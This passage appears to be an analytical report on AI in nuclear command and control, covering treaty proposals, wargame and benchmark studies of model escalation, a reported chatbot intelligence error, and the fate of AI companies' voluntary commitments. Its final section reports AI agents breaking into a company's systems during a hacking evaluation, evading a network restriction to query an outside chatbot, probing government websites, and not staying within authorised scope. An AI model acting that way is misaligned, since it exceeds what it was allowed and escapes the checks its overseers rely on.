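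The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly holds in the declaration that an automated system should never make the final decision to launch. The treaty it proposes would prohibit the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, control and launch systems. The hardest question is which uses count as reckless, and the wording leaves this open. A government that uses AI to assess warnings will consider its own use careful. The assembly also wants developers to publish the principles that guide their models and to be liable if the models depart from them. That would make a published nuclear limit legally enforceable, at least where it governs the model's own behaviour.

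### Whether a treaty would do better

Leahy takes hope from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Around 1960, he writes, 13 countries had nuclear weapons or were seeking or considering them, and many people expected the number to grow. Nine countries have them today. The treaty probably helped, along with alliances and pressure from the superpowers. But it mainly stopped countries from acquiring a weapon they lacked, and its inspectors could look for enrichment plants and count fuel rods. A treaty on AI in launch decisions would have to restrain countries that already have the weapons, and its inspectors would have to examine software inside those countries' most secret systems. The Future of Life Institute concedes in its framework that verification would be particularly difficult because algorithms, unlike missiles, are invisible.

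Supporters of the Global Call answer that determined coalitions have produced binding treaties even when the largest military powers refused to join, as with landmines. The countries that joined a similar treaty on nuclear launch would have no launch decisions to restrict, but they could in principle require any AI company that sells in their markets to refuse nuclear launch work elsewhere. That would turn a voluntary limit into a legal one. The United States would surely resist a foreign law restricting what its suppliers could sell to the Pentagon.

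Defenders of company limits reply that binding rules may take many years, while a company can act this month. Most nuclear-armed states would not support even the General Assembly's non-binding resolution. The Global Call also accepts a role for company action, since it calls for international rules to "build upon and enforce" voluntary corporate commitments.

This reply would fail if company promises made legislators complacent. Some evidence from the United States suggests they don't, since the Senate committee adopted its nuclear ban in June 2026, four months after Anthropic and OpenAI announced their red lines. The dispute over those red lines may even have helped by drawing attention to the lack of a law.

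Advocates of binding rules should view company limits more favorably if outsiders could confirm that one had survived a change of administration or the loss of a large contract. They should also expect less of a treaty if trials showed that inspectors could not check classified software without exposing military secrets. A treaty would then depend on trust in governments, much as a company's promise depends on trust in the company, though breaking the treaty would do more diplomatic damage.

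### The claim that nobody would hand over the decision

*AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, a June 2026 commentary from AI Frontiers, calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons "purely symbolic". Part of its argument is technical. An enemy could try to fool an AI system with false data, and developers have no record of past nuclear wars on which to train it. But its main argument is that leaders would not give up the decision. They are confident in their own judgement and would not defer to a machine on a Supreme Court nomination, let alone on the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian leaders guard their power even more closely. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, has the authority to launch.

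Militaries also have little need for AI at this point, according to the same commentary. AI is useful in conventional war because forces must find thousands of moving targets and strike them again and again. Nuclear weapons mostly have large targets that planners chose in advance. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. (Secret projects would not appear in published requests, so this is only moderate evidence.)

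This is convincing as a prediction about task 5, the choice to strike. Even the Soviet designers of Perimeter apparently left the final choice to officers. The commentary is less convincing about advice. It assumes that a leader would not follow a machine against his or her own judgement, but a president can judge whether missiles are in the air only from what the warning system and staff report. Its claim that militaries are not spending on AI for nuclear decisions also fits poorly with the testimony of Strategic Command's head, who called AI integral to the command's mission.

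The commentary also contains the best reason to doubt that leaders will always keep the launch decision. It warns that hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors and defences, could cut the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to under 10 minutes. The effect may be smaller, because infrared satellites would still detect the rocket that launches the glider, and the delay would mostly affect confirmation by radar. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter because it feared losing its leadership before it could respond. If that fear returns, leaders might again arrange for an automatic response, and a company's refusal would no longer be redundant.

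The argument that company limits are redundant would fail if there were proof that a nuclear-armed state had tested an automated launch system, or had plans for one that takes over when leaders cannot be reached. The argument would be weaker if experiments found that experienced officials abandoned their own view of a crisis because a model's output contradicted it, since this would show that officials' confidence in their own judgment is a poor safeguard.

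### The claim that the danger lies elsewhere

Other critics think AI does endanger nuclear decisions, but that launch is the wrong place to draw the line. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams calls human authority over launch important but "not sufficient". She writes that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting, so it could influence how leaders interpret a warning or judge an adversary's intentions. She asks what human control means if AI has shortened decision time so much that people have to rely on AI to keep up.

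Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, describes the same trap in CNAS's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (2026). Each side uses more autonomy to counter the other's, until people can no longer supervise everything the machines do and have to trust them. This could cancel the benefit Vaddi hopes for. In a hypothetical case, AI cuts the staff's analysis from four minutes to one, which gives the president three more minutes to think. If an adversary then fields a weapon that arrives three minutes sooner, the president has no more time than before and now cannot do without the AI.

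The danger may even begin outside the nuclear forces. According to the Future of Life Institute's framework, China relies heavily on land-based missiles that survive by moving around. If Chinese leaders came to believe that American AI could find all of these missiles in satellite images, they might feel pressure to use them early in a crisis, before losing them. This could happen even if every human in both countries' launch sequences did their job properly. A company's ban on using its AI to choose strikes would not prevent this, and even a ban on using it to plan attacks on nuclear forces might not cover the routine image analysis that caused the fear.

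These critics want governments to examine and slow down the whole system. Williams proposes fail-safe reviews, independent and periodic examinations of how nuclear weapons could be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately. Both assumptions may fail for AI, so reviewers would first have to find out where the military uses it. For example, they could trace each claim in a briefing prepared for the president during an exercise to its source, which would reveal the indirect route that worries Shanahan. In a February statement, members of networks within the European Leadership Network (2026) urged every nuclear-armed state to strengthen its fail-safe measures, citing the use of AI in attack warning and threat assessment.

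Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, recommends independent audits, regular reports on AI in nuclear operations, and "firebreaks", which automatically block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. He also wants nuclear states to give up postures that call for prompt retaliation. The Rome assembly made the same request.

Slower launch postures could reduce the danger from false warnings more than any contract term. If a president plans to fire back before the warheads land, a false warning can start a war within minutes, but a president who plans to wait will learn the warning was false when nothing arrives. Waiting is a serious risk, because a real attack might destroy the land-based missiles and kill the leadership. The United States could rely on its submarines to retaliate, but a country with few of them has more reason to refuse to wait.

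Supporters of company limits can accept nearly all of this and still see a use for contracts. Williams notes that frontier model developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI. A company could therefore make its help conditional on a fail-safe review and agree to give the reviewers its records of how the model fails. Governments can ignore these proposals, as they have ignored many others, so a supplier's condition might be the only pressure for a review. That pressure would be weak if a rival offered the same model without the condition.

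The strength of these critics' argument depends mainly on whether a company can see how its model is used. If a vendor could reliably tell that staff were using its model for warning or targeting on a classified network, and could stop them without endangering an operation, company limits could protect the tasks that worry Williams and Kimball. Otherwise, only the government can protect those tasks. A review that found little AI in warning and targeting would also weaken their argument, because the launch decision would then be the main thing left to protect.

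## Evidence on AI advice in nuclear crises

Critics such as Williams and Kimball expect AI to cause harm through bad advice, before anyone orders a launch. That would require models to give poor or erratic advice in a crisis and the people receiving it not to notice. Researchers have tested the models with simulated crises and multiple-choice questions. The most discussed evidence on whether people notice bad advice is a September 2026 CNN report that American forces nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.

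### Payne's simulated crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London had three models play national leaders in a nuclear crisis: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, totalling 21 games and 329 turns. Payne invented two nuclear-armed states loosely based on the Cold War rivals. One had better technology, while the other had stronger conventional forces and a leader inclined to take risks.

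On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action. The two could differ, so a model could bluff. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from a ladder of 30 actions that ran from complete surrender through diplomacy, conventional war and nuclear threats to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored the ladder from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but showed the models only verbal descriptions. Occasionally the software replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or an unauthorised act. Only the side whose action was replaced was told.

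Twelve of the games had a stated deadline and nine did not. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four games against its rivals, and its median peak on the ladder was 175, the score for nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak was 900, above the score for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the story.

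This result is less relevant to the seven minutes in Blair's timeline than it first appears, because the deadline limited the number of turns and did not require GPT-5.2 to think any faster. The model could take into account that a losing position would soon become final. The closest real case is probably a slow crisis with a fixed end, such as one in which an ally will fall within a week.

The games also tested whether models can predict an adversary's next move, which is part of task 3 (briefing). The predictions were fairly good in games without deadlines, where Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on the ladder, but they could fail badly near a deadline. In one game, Claude was close to winning on turn 11 of 12. It interpreted GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness and predicted that GPT-5.2 would carry out a nuclear demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike instead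 and won.

At least one of the failures Payne describes looks worse than it was. By his own account, GPT-5.2 had chosen to give a final nuclear warning, and the accident mechanism turned it into an all-out nuclear war. Payne faults Gemini for predicting only a nuclear threat, but that prediction was close to what GPT-5.2 had chosen.

### What counted as using a nuclear weapon

In 95 per cent of games in Payne's main results, both sides made nuclear signals that stop short of an attack, such as alerts, posturing and demonstrations. People often cite the study for the claim that AI models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. That claim may be true, but the figure in the main results does not measure it.

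Payne counts tactical use separately from strategic war. Tactical use means actually using nuclear weapons meant for military targets in the area of the fighting, and strategic war means a full exchange of nuclear strikes on the two sides' homelands. The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical use | Threat of a strategic strike | Strategic nuclear war |
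|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The percentages for tactical use therefore correspond to 32 of the 42 sides. Depending on how those sides were paired, at least one side reached tactical use in 16 to 21 of the 21 games. The popular claim corresponds to 20 games, which is within this range.

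The figures probably overstate deliberate use. Payne's category for tactical use covers every score from 450 upwards, including some threats, such as the threat of a strategic strike (850). If he counted strictly by score, a side that jumped from conventional fighting to that threat would count as having used tactical weapons without firing any. Accidents also occurred in 86 per cent of the games and account for both of GPT-5.2's strategic wars, although some of the paper's notes describe these as the model's choice. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, on turn 4 of a scenario about the fear of a first strike.

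Fourteen games are too few to establish that Claude's refusal to start a strategic war is a "bright red line", as Payne describes it. A model with a one in ten chance of choosing all-out war in each game would still avoid it in all 14 about 23 per cent of the time.

The escalation ladder had eight options for giving something up, from a minimal concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them in 21 games, even when it was losing. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting positions, which made up about 7 per cent of moves. Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down. After 268 nuclear-level moves, the other side de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time.

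### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

Models may show aggression in a game with a winner that they would not show when asked for advice. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked models for recommendations instead. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and at Scale AI, an AI company. Two of them, both specialists in international security, wrote 151 short scenarios. Of these, 76 concern escalation in a crisis, and the rest cover arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons, and stopping another state from acquiring them.

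In each escalation scenario, the model advises a named country by choosing one of five options: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Varying the country and adding sentences to the scenarios produced 9,514 prompts. Eight models from American and Chinese developers answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, for about 380,000 responses in total. The scenarios have no correct answers. The main measure is the nuclear-option rate, the share of responses that recommend threatening or using nuclear force.

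That rate ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, another Chinese model. Nearly all of these answers were threats. No model recommended nuclear use in as many as 2 per cent of escalation responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

The models did much worse at answering the same question consistently. The table shows how often all five answers to an escalation prompt agreed, and how often the five included both a nuclear and a non-nuclear recommendation.

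| Model | All five answers agreed | Mixed nuclear and non-nuclear |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3 | 37% | 27% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

Some of this disagreement comes from the test itself. Jensen and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 1, which leaves some randomness in each answer. A lower temperature would probably make the answers repeat more often, but a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Gemini was the most consistent model on these prompts and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 per cent of responses.

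The country being advised mattered more than the wording. Averaged across the models, the nuclear-option rate was 31 per cent when they advised North Korea and about 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The difference may reflect countries' nuclear doctrines rather than bias, since the models sometimes reasoned from them. Of the responses advising China that the researchers read closely, a quarter mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The difference could still mislead a planner who asks a model to play North Korea in an exercise, if the model overestimates how readily North Korea makes nuclear threats.

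The researchers tested the effect of wording by adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and raised a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased the nuclear-option rate by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, and had no significant effect on the other five models. A version that mentioned a tactical strike instead of a strategic one significantly changed only DeepSeek's rate. For most of the models, it therefore made little difference whether the wording raised a tactical or a strategic strike, a distinction that a human adviser would be expected to care about a great deal.

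The models almost never refused to answer. GLM had the most missing answers, with just over 200 failures and five refusals out of more than 47,000 responses. The questions were plainly hypothetical, and a company may be happy for researchers to ask them. Still, the refusal training in these versions evidently did not block advice on nuclear escalation.

### Why the two studies differ so much

Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It crossed the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 64 per cent of Payne's games but recommended nuclear use in under 2 per cent of the benchmark's escalation responses. Part of the gap arises because a game gives a model many chances to escalate. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, still well below 64 per cent.

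Payne's set-up probably accounts for much of the rest. His models played leaders who could win or lose, and he assigned them personalities, including one he described to them as unpredictable. The scenarios could also push them towards force. In one game, Claude cited the scenario's explicit statement that the opportunity might not come again, and concluded that it had to press its advantage. A model that follows such instructions is playing its part well, but it might give quite different advice to a real president who asked for ways to end a crisis.

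The benchmark has the opposite weakness of making restraint easy. Each question stands alone, so a model never has to deal with the consequences of its last answer or face an enemy that has just called its bluff. It also cannot recommend waiting for more information or opening a private channel to the other side. When the researchers offered "None of the above" in a small follow-up, the models chose it in 19 per cent of escalation responses, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

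Neither study shows how people would have responded. Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his game remarkably high by historical standards, but nuclear weapons have been used in war only twice, both times in 1945 against a country that had none. Officers playing the same game, knowing that nobody would die, might also have used nuclear weapons often. The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, partly because its designers expected experts to disagree sharply.

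Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne describes the models in that study as "significantly more aggressive" than the human participants. Jensen and colleagues say more mildly that the models' responses "can be more aggressive". They also point out that the game had no nuclear options, so it is only a weak comparison for nuclear advice.

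AI models change faster than researchers can study them. Rivera and colleagues (2024) ran wargames among invented nations with models of GPT-4's generation. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The study started much of this debate, but its results are now out of date. The companies have also released successors to the models that Payne tested. Newer models may be more restrained, or they may be better at finding reasons to escalate, and only new tests can settle which. Even those tests would be weak evidence of how a military product with its own instructions, documents and tools would behave. Jensen and colleagues think evaluators should test such products separately.

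These objections least affect the finding that a model's behaviour in one setting does not reliably predict its behaviour in another. GPT-5.2 looked almost passive until Payne gave it a deadline. In the benchmark, Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis but declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. A company that tested its model only in calm, open-ended scenarios could report in good faith that the model was restrained and be wrong about how it would behave in a crisis.

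These studies all concern tasks 3 to 5, predicting an adversary's moves and choosing what to do. None tested whether a model could tell from satellite or radar data if an attack was real, so they provide no evidence on McGuire's claim that AI will greatly improve early warning.

### Settings that reduce escalation

If small changes can make a model more aggressive, other changes should be able to restrain it. Jensen and colleagues report a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when the prompt told them to reason in Japanese rather than English. This shows that a high strike rate is not a fixed property of a model. Telling a model to reason in Japanese would not be a sensible safeguard in a real command centre, but a customer could look for more sensible instructions with the same effect.

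A military could also choose a different model. On the benchmark's escalation scenarios, switching from GLM to ERNIE would cut the nuclear-option rate by almost two thirds, far more than any of the added sentences did. Payne's results suggest a third approach, which is to avoid telling a model that defeat at a certain time will be final, though this may be impossible in a real crisis where that is true.

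These options weaken the claim that models are inherently too escalatory to advise on nuclear weapons. But a lower rate of escalation does not necessarily mean better advice. If an instruction made a model recommend restraint in every case, the model could not help identify when restraint is dangerous, and an adversary that knew about the instruction could exploit it. GPT-5.2 lost Payne's open-ended games in roughly this way, because its opponents learned that they could escalate against it safely. Whoever writes the instructions would also have some influence over the options a president sees, probably without the president knowing.

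### Whether people catch a model's mistakes

Defenders of AI advice usually argue that a human will check it. Testing this claim requires human participants. An experiment could put officers through a realistic crisis, some with an AI adviser and some without, and plant errors in some of the advice. It could then measure how often the officers with AI caught the errors, and whether they made better decisions overall than the officers without it, who would also make mistakes.

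Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues studied people working with models. Payne's models played each other, and the models in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark answered alone. Jensen and colleagues propose studying people working with models as future work, to establish whether the tendencies they measured change real decisions. Until someone studies this in nuclear staff, nobody can reliably quantify automation bias in a launch decision.

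Payne cites experiments by Schwartz and Horowitz on how people see AI in nuclear crises, but these measured the credibility of automated threats, not the effect of AI advice. They found that a nuclear threat backed by an automated system may be more credible because humans have less control over it. This gives a leader a motive to automate retaliation, which people who argue that nobody would ever hand over the decision tend to overlook.

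The benchmark suggests how a careful officer could miss a bad recommendation. Each answer came with a short rationale, and an officer who asks once sees only one answer and its reasons. On about a quarter of the escalation prompts, asking five times would have produced both nuclear and non-nuclear advice. Staff could easily detect this inconsistency by repeating the question, but repetition would not reveal an error that the model makes every time.

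### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

*US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, 2026) describes the best-known example of people failing to catch a model's mistake. In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military. It claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

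Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises the rest of CNN's account. A special operations analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which military officials treated like any other.

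Four sources told CNN that the military moved towards intercepting the ship. Two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, discovered that AI had helped produce it, and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

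No official has publicly confirmed this. The Pentagon did not answer CNN's questions. A Pentagon official later neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling the Daily Beast, in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, that the department does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations and is committed to verifying intelligence rigorously. Other accounts, such as The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*, repeat CNN's reporting without adding independent evidence, so their number does not make the story more likely to be true.

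Three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have called for the inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

CNN also could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, or what the ship was really carrying. A former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". Even if that is right, the developer is still unknown, so the incident is not evidence against any particular company's model.

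Biddle (2026) offers the boldest reading of the incident, arguing in The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that it "could have genuinely led to the extinction of the species". CNN's account, which he relies on for the incident, supports much less than that. The planned operation was a boarding by conventional forces, and none of the accounts mentions nuclear forces. It could have ended in nuclear war only if China had responded with force and both governments had then kept escalating. An attack on a Chinese ship would have been dangerous, but the headline's "almost" leaves out several decisions that people had yet to make.

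Biddle's stronger point is that the model misled the military under direct human supervision. If CNN's account is accurate, the analyst accepted the chatbot's conclusion and other officials then accepted the analyst's report. People eventually caught the error, which supports human review, but aircraft were already in the air by then. They caught it because they had time for a second look, which a president with seven minutes would have much less opportunity to take.

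The incident also closely resembles the indirect route that worries Shanahan. The White House framework with the labelling rule was in force until 5 June, so it probably still applied. CNN's account does not establish whether anyone followed the rule, but officials discovered only late that AI had been used, so a clear label was probably missing.

According to a summary by the Romanian broadcaster Știrile ProTV, *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, one of CNN's sources said that such errors had also occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies as the tools spread. Several sources said that young analysts were especially likely to trust AI without questioning it enough, and some older officials blamed pressure to produce reports faster. This sounds like automation bias, but it is the impression of unnamed officials, who may have other reasons to dislike the tools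 or the people using them.

The senators' letter cites public reports of a second kind of failure, in which an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data during an American strike in Minab, Iran. If those reports are right, the fault lay in the data, and a more capable model could have made the same mistake. Asking it five times would have produced the same wrong answer each time, and an officer could have caught the error only by checking a more recent source.

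## How voluntary AI commitments have fared under commercial competition

If staff may miss a model's mistakes, companies could keep their models out of nuclear work altogether. But that would prevent a use only if every capable supplier refused, because the Pentagon needs just one. AI companies' past promises give some idea of how likely that is. Few of those promises concerned weapons, but they faced the same commercial pressure that a nuclear limit would.

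### The supplier arithmetic

Suppose four companies make models good enough for a nuclear task, and each independently has an 80 per cent chance of refusing to supply one. The chance that all four refuse is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent. The Pentagon would therefore have about a 59 per cent chance of finding a willing supplier, even though each company would probably refuse. The table gives the chance that every supplier refuses, using other invented figures.

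| Chance that each company refuses | Two suppliers | Four suppliers | Six suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 36% | 13% | 5% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 26% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 74% |
| 98% | 96% | 92% | 89% |

The bottom rows are probably closer to the truth for the launch decision itself, since no government has announced that it wants to buy a model for that. Companies are more likely to give in to competition over decision support, which is a real market, so the top row may be closer there.

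A limit also has to last. A company with a 95 per cent chance of keeping its promise in any given year has about a 60 per cent chance of keeping it for ten years. The chance that four such companies would all keep it for ten years is only about 13 per cent.

Real companies don't decide independently, because they watch each other and deal with the same customer. If each of the four still has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent. It would be 80 per cent if they always acted together, perhaps under a joint promise that lapsed for everyone when one company left. It would be 20 per cent if no more than one company ever gave in, which could happen if the first to accept won the whole contract and the others had nothing to gain by following.

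Government pressure also links the companies' decisions. In a hypothetical case, nobody presses the four companies half the time, and each has a 95 per cent chance of refusing. The other half of the time, the government threatens all of them, and each company's chance of refusing drops to 65 per cent. Each company still refuses 80 per cent of the time on average. All four refuse about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if each decided independently with a constant 80 per cent chance of refusing. Under the threat, however, all four refuse only 18 per cent of the time, so the average overstates how well the limit holds when it is tested.

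Open-weight models reduce the chance of blocking a use, because nobody can refuse access to them. If an open model is good enough for the task, that chance falls to zero, whatever the other companies do. If there is an even chance that it is good enough, the original 41 per cent falls to about 20 per cent. A licence can forbid military use, but the developer cannot see what users do with a downloaded copy, and it can also change the terms. Meta's licence for its Llama models banned military use, but in November 2024 the company made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors.

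### Scoring the 2023 White House commitments

The most systematic evidence on how often AI companies keep their promises concerns the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*. The eight commitments cover subjects such as testing models, securing them against theft and reporting their limitations. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September and Apple in July 2024. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covered the same issues.

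Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. One is whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats, and another is whether it brings in outsiders to attack its models. A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76 per cent and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

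The 16 companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73, while Apple came last with 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, which are the firms that matter most for a nuclear limit, averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten companies.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal to copy a model. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because Palantir was counted as scoring zero in the first and full marks in the second. The average for rewarding outsiders who report flaws was 34 per cent. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models received the points automatically.

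A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company might have good reasons for not disclosing how it secures its model weights. The researchers used no leaks or press reports, so a company could also lose points for poor documentation or gain them for good public relations. They also had no baseline. Companies already tested their models and described the models' capabilities before 2023, and Wang and colleagues could not establish which of these things the companies would have done without the commitments.

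The commitments also required few sacrifices from companies. Ee and O'Brien noted in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the original text did not explain how test results should affect the decision to release a model, or when a company should publish its weights. No commitment required a company to turn down a customer, and none covered military use. The list of dangers to test for includes radiological weapons, but the concern is again that a model might make weapons easier to obtain or use. An average of 53 per cent on such undemanding commitments is a discouraging sign for one that would cost a company sales.

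In principle, a nuclear limit might be easier to score. Wang and colleagues blame much of the trouble on vague wording such as "protect children", and recommend precise commitments, fitted to each company's role, with regular public reports. "The customer will not use the model to draft nuclear strike options" is precise enough that a breach would be clear, but outsiders might not find out about it.

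Shortly before Trump returned to office, a reporter asked all 16 signatories of the 2023 promises whether they would keep them. According to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*, only some explicitly said yes, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. Nobody formally cancelled the companies' promises, but they mattered less once the administration that had asked for them was gone.

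### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise at a summit in Seoul (not the September summit on military AI there, which produced the Blueprint for Action). The companies, which included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, agreed to publish frameworks for measuring the risks of their most capable models. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* quotes Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, as saying that in extreme cases they had also committed "to not develop or deploy AI models if the risks cannot be sufficiently mitigated".

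Most of the large signatories published frameworks. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* lists new or updated ones from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Emirati company G42 around the time of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A deadline, attention from governments and the low cost of publishing a framework seem to have helped.

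The promise to stop is harder to assess because each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable and whether its safeguards are sufficient. A company can therefore honestly conclude that it never has to stop. These frameworks also generally do not limit sales to nuclear customers.

### Three promises that companies withdrew

OpenAI's usage policy used to forbid "military and warfare" uses. On 10 January 2024 the company replaced this ban with a broader rule against using its service to harm people, which gave "develop or use weapons" as an example. It did not point out that it had removed the military ban, and The Intercept reported the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted universal principles that were easy to remember and apply. It also said some national security uses fitted its mission, citing its work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source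 software.

The phrase "military and warfare" was already clear, though clearer wording is a reasonable aim. The second reason is more informative, because the old ban would have made any work with the Pentagon awkward. The ban was also very broad. Read literally, it might have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to write up its appointments, so dropping it did not mean that OpenAI had decided to help with weapons.

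Google published AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on analysing drone footage for the Pentagon. The principles listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury to people". On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. In its new principles, it promises "appropriate human oversight" and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, gave competition as a reason, writing that there was a global contest for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

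Google's 2018 wording, its strongest promise, would have covered the end of the nuclear launch sequence better than the beginning. It would have banned software built to release a nuclear weapon, because the weapon's principal purpose is to injure people or threaten to. It probably would not have banned a general model that summarised warning data, because that is not the model's principal purpose.

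Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up. A rewritten policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. The news outlets Semafor and Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe.

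Here a supplier is using the supplier arithmetic to justify its own decision, and the argument is serious. But any company can make it at any time, because a competitor will nearly always be close behind. The change is also hard to reconcile with Donelan's account of what the companies promised in Seoul, which included no exception for a close race.

Two days after the new policy took effect, Amodei publicly refused the Pentagon's terms. In a single week, Anthropic gave up one promise because of its rivals and risked losing a large customer to keep another. One explanation is that the company could have lost its place among the leading developers during a long pause, whereas the Pentagon was one customer among many. If so, a nuclear limit is more likely to last than a pledge to pause, as long as defence remains a modest part of a company's business.

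These three cases do not show how often promises fail, because journalists report withdrawn promises and seldom write about those that companies keep. Google's weapons pledge also lasted more than six years, longer than most administrations. But all three companies could change their policies alone, and OpenAI's change would have attracted less attention if a reporter had not compared the two versions. A contract that required both parties' consent and public notice for any change would have made each withdrawal harder.

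### The pauses of 2026

Companies have also accepted delays to their work. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation of their hacking skills. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

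A second pause followed in September. OpenAI said it would stop all other tool-using training, evaluation and operation of its most capable models, and it defined tools broadly. The Press Trust of India reported that the trigger was an agent that got around a network restriction during training and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Soon afterwards Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users had authorised.

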